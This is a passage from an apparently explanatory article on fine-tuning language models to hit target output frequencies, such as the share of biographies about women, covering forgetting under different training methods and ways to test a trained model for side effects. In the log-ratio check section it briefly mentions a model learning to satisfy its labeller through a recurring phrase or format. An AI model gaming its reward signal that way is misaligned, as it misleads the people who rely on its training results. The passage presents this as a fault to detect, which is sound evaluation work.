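They then calculated which distribution, of those that give only correct answers, is closest to the original network's, and fine-tuned the network on it. The network forgot less this way than with any other method they tried, including reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that aiming for the closest distribution protects behaviour outside the target, although the network was small and the constraint was pointwise.

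The evidence from language models is less direct. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on fixed example answers lowered them as the model improved at its new task. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions to find out why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The two methods that trained on the model's own current outputs changed the model less than the two that used fixed examples, whether or not the method also penalised wrong answers.

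These results are compatible with those of Kruszewski and colleagues, whose model wrote the same Lean proof 16 times after reinforcement learning, because the two groups measured different things. A model can keep its scores on unrelated tests and still lose most of its variety on the task it trained on. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest distribution, but the proof assumes an idealised family of models that doesn't include neural networks. They say they don't know why a larger divergence causes forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

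For frequency targets, the source of the training texts probably matters more than the algorithm. Fine-tuning on outputs from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. The safest examples should therefore be the base model's own outputs, filtered by rejection sampling to match the target frequencies. Training on another model's stories that meet the targets would also teach the base model unwanted vocabulary and style from that model.

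### Testing a trained model

A test of side effects should compare the trained model with the closest distribution, not with the base model. Otherwise, the fall in biographies about sport from 19.3% to 15% would look like damage, even though the target requires it. We can draw outputs from the base model, give each one its weight, and compare the weighted frequencies of as many properties as possible with those in the trained model's outputs. Useful properties include length, topic, sentiment, common names and the share of unclear cases. If 9% of the trained model's biographies are about sport instead of 15%, training caused the difference.

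A classifier can detect differences that are missing from a list of properties chosen in advance. We train it to distinguish the trained model's outputs from an equal number of samples from the closest distribution, which we can draw by rejection sampling. If it does no better than chance on new texts, it has found no difference. If it is right 60% of the time, the share of texts it attributes to the trained model is 20 percentage points higher among that model's outputs than among the samples. Reading the texts it classifies with the most confidence should show what has changed.

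When the probabilities are available, a simpler check is to compute the logarithm of $\pi(x)/a(x)$ for each text the trained model produces. Under the closest distribution, this value is 1.91 for every biography of a woman and −0.62 for every other biography. Training adds some scatter, but a value of 10 means the text has become 22,000 times more likely. If several such texts share a phrase or format, the model has probably learned to satisfy the labeller by using it.

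#### Comparing outputs within each category

The next step is to compare the base model's biographies of women with the trained model's, and likewise for men. This comparison needs no weights because the closest distribution preserves the proportions within each category, so any real difference is training error. For example, nearly all the women might be singers, a few names might keep recurring, or the biographies might be shorter than before. Comparing all biographies together can miss such errors. If biographies of women became a tenth shorter and those of men a tenth longer, the overall average length would hardly change.

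Detecting changes within a rare category takes a large sample. Getting 500 biographies of women from the base model takes about 6,800 drafts. With 500 biographies from each model, the difference in a property that occurs 20% of the time has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Someone who tests 50 properties at the usual 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms, so any difference needs checking on a fresh sample.

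#### Trying unrelated prompts

For a prompt without a target, the closest distribution is the base model's own, so any divergence from it is spillover. We can measure this without a labeller by averaging the same logarithm over the trained model's responses. The best prompts to start with resemble the training prompts but already fix the category, such as a request for a story about a lawyer named Tom or a biography of a real person. The trained model might call Tom "she" or describe a real man as a woman. The test should also include questions of fact, because a model trained to write about women and men equally often might start claiming that half of all lawyers are women.

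More distant prompts should cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A benchmark can reveal damage only if the base model scores well above chance on it. Lower scores or higher divergence on these prompts suggest forgetting. The remedy is to mix such prompts into the training data and penalise any change in the model's responses to them.

#### Varying the temperature and the wording

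Many services sample at a *temperature* below 1, which makes likely tokens likelier, so a frequency that is correct at temperature 1 can be wrong at a lower one. Suppose a character's first name decides the gender, and the model gives two men's names a probability of 25% each and twenty women's names 2.5% each. Women make up 50% of the characters at temperature 1, but 27% at 0.7 and 9% at 0.5. A steering token with equal probabilities for women and men stays balanced at any temperature. With a target of 21% women, however, the share would fall to 13% at 0.7 unless the sampler kept that token at temperature 1.

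Jiang and colleagues varied the temperature and two other sampling settings for one of their models, and their method had the lowest error of the methods compared at every setting. The frequencies could still have missed their targets, so it is better to measure them at the settings users will get.

The frequencies may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Smith and colleagues used a single template for all their stories, and it asked for male and female characters with roughly equal probability. Few users would include that request. If the share of women returns to its old value when the request is removed, the model has learned to balance only one prompt, and training needs a wider range of phrasings.
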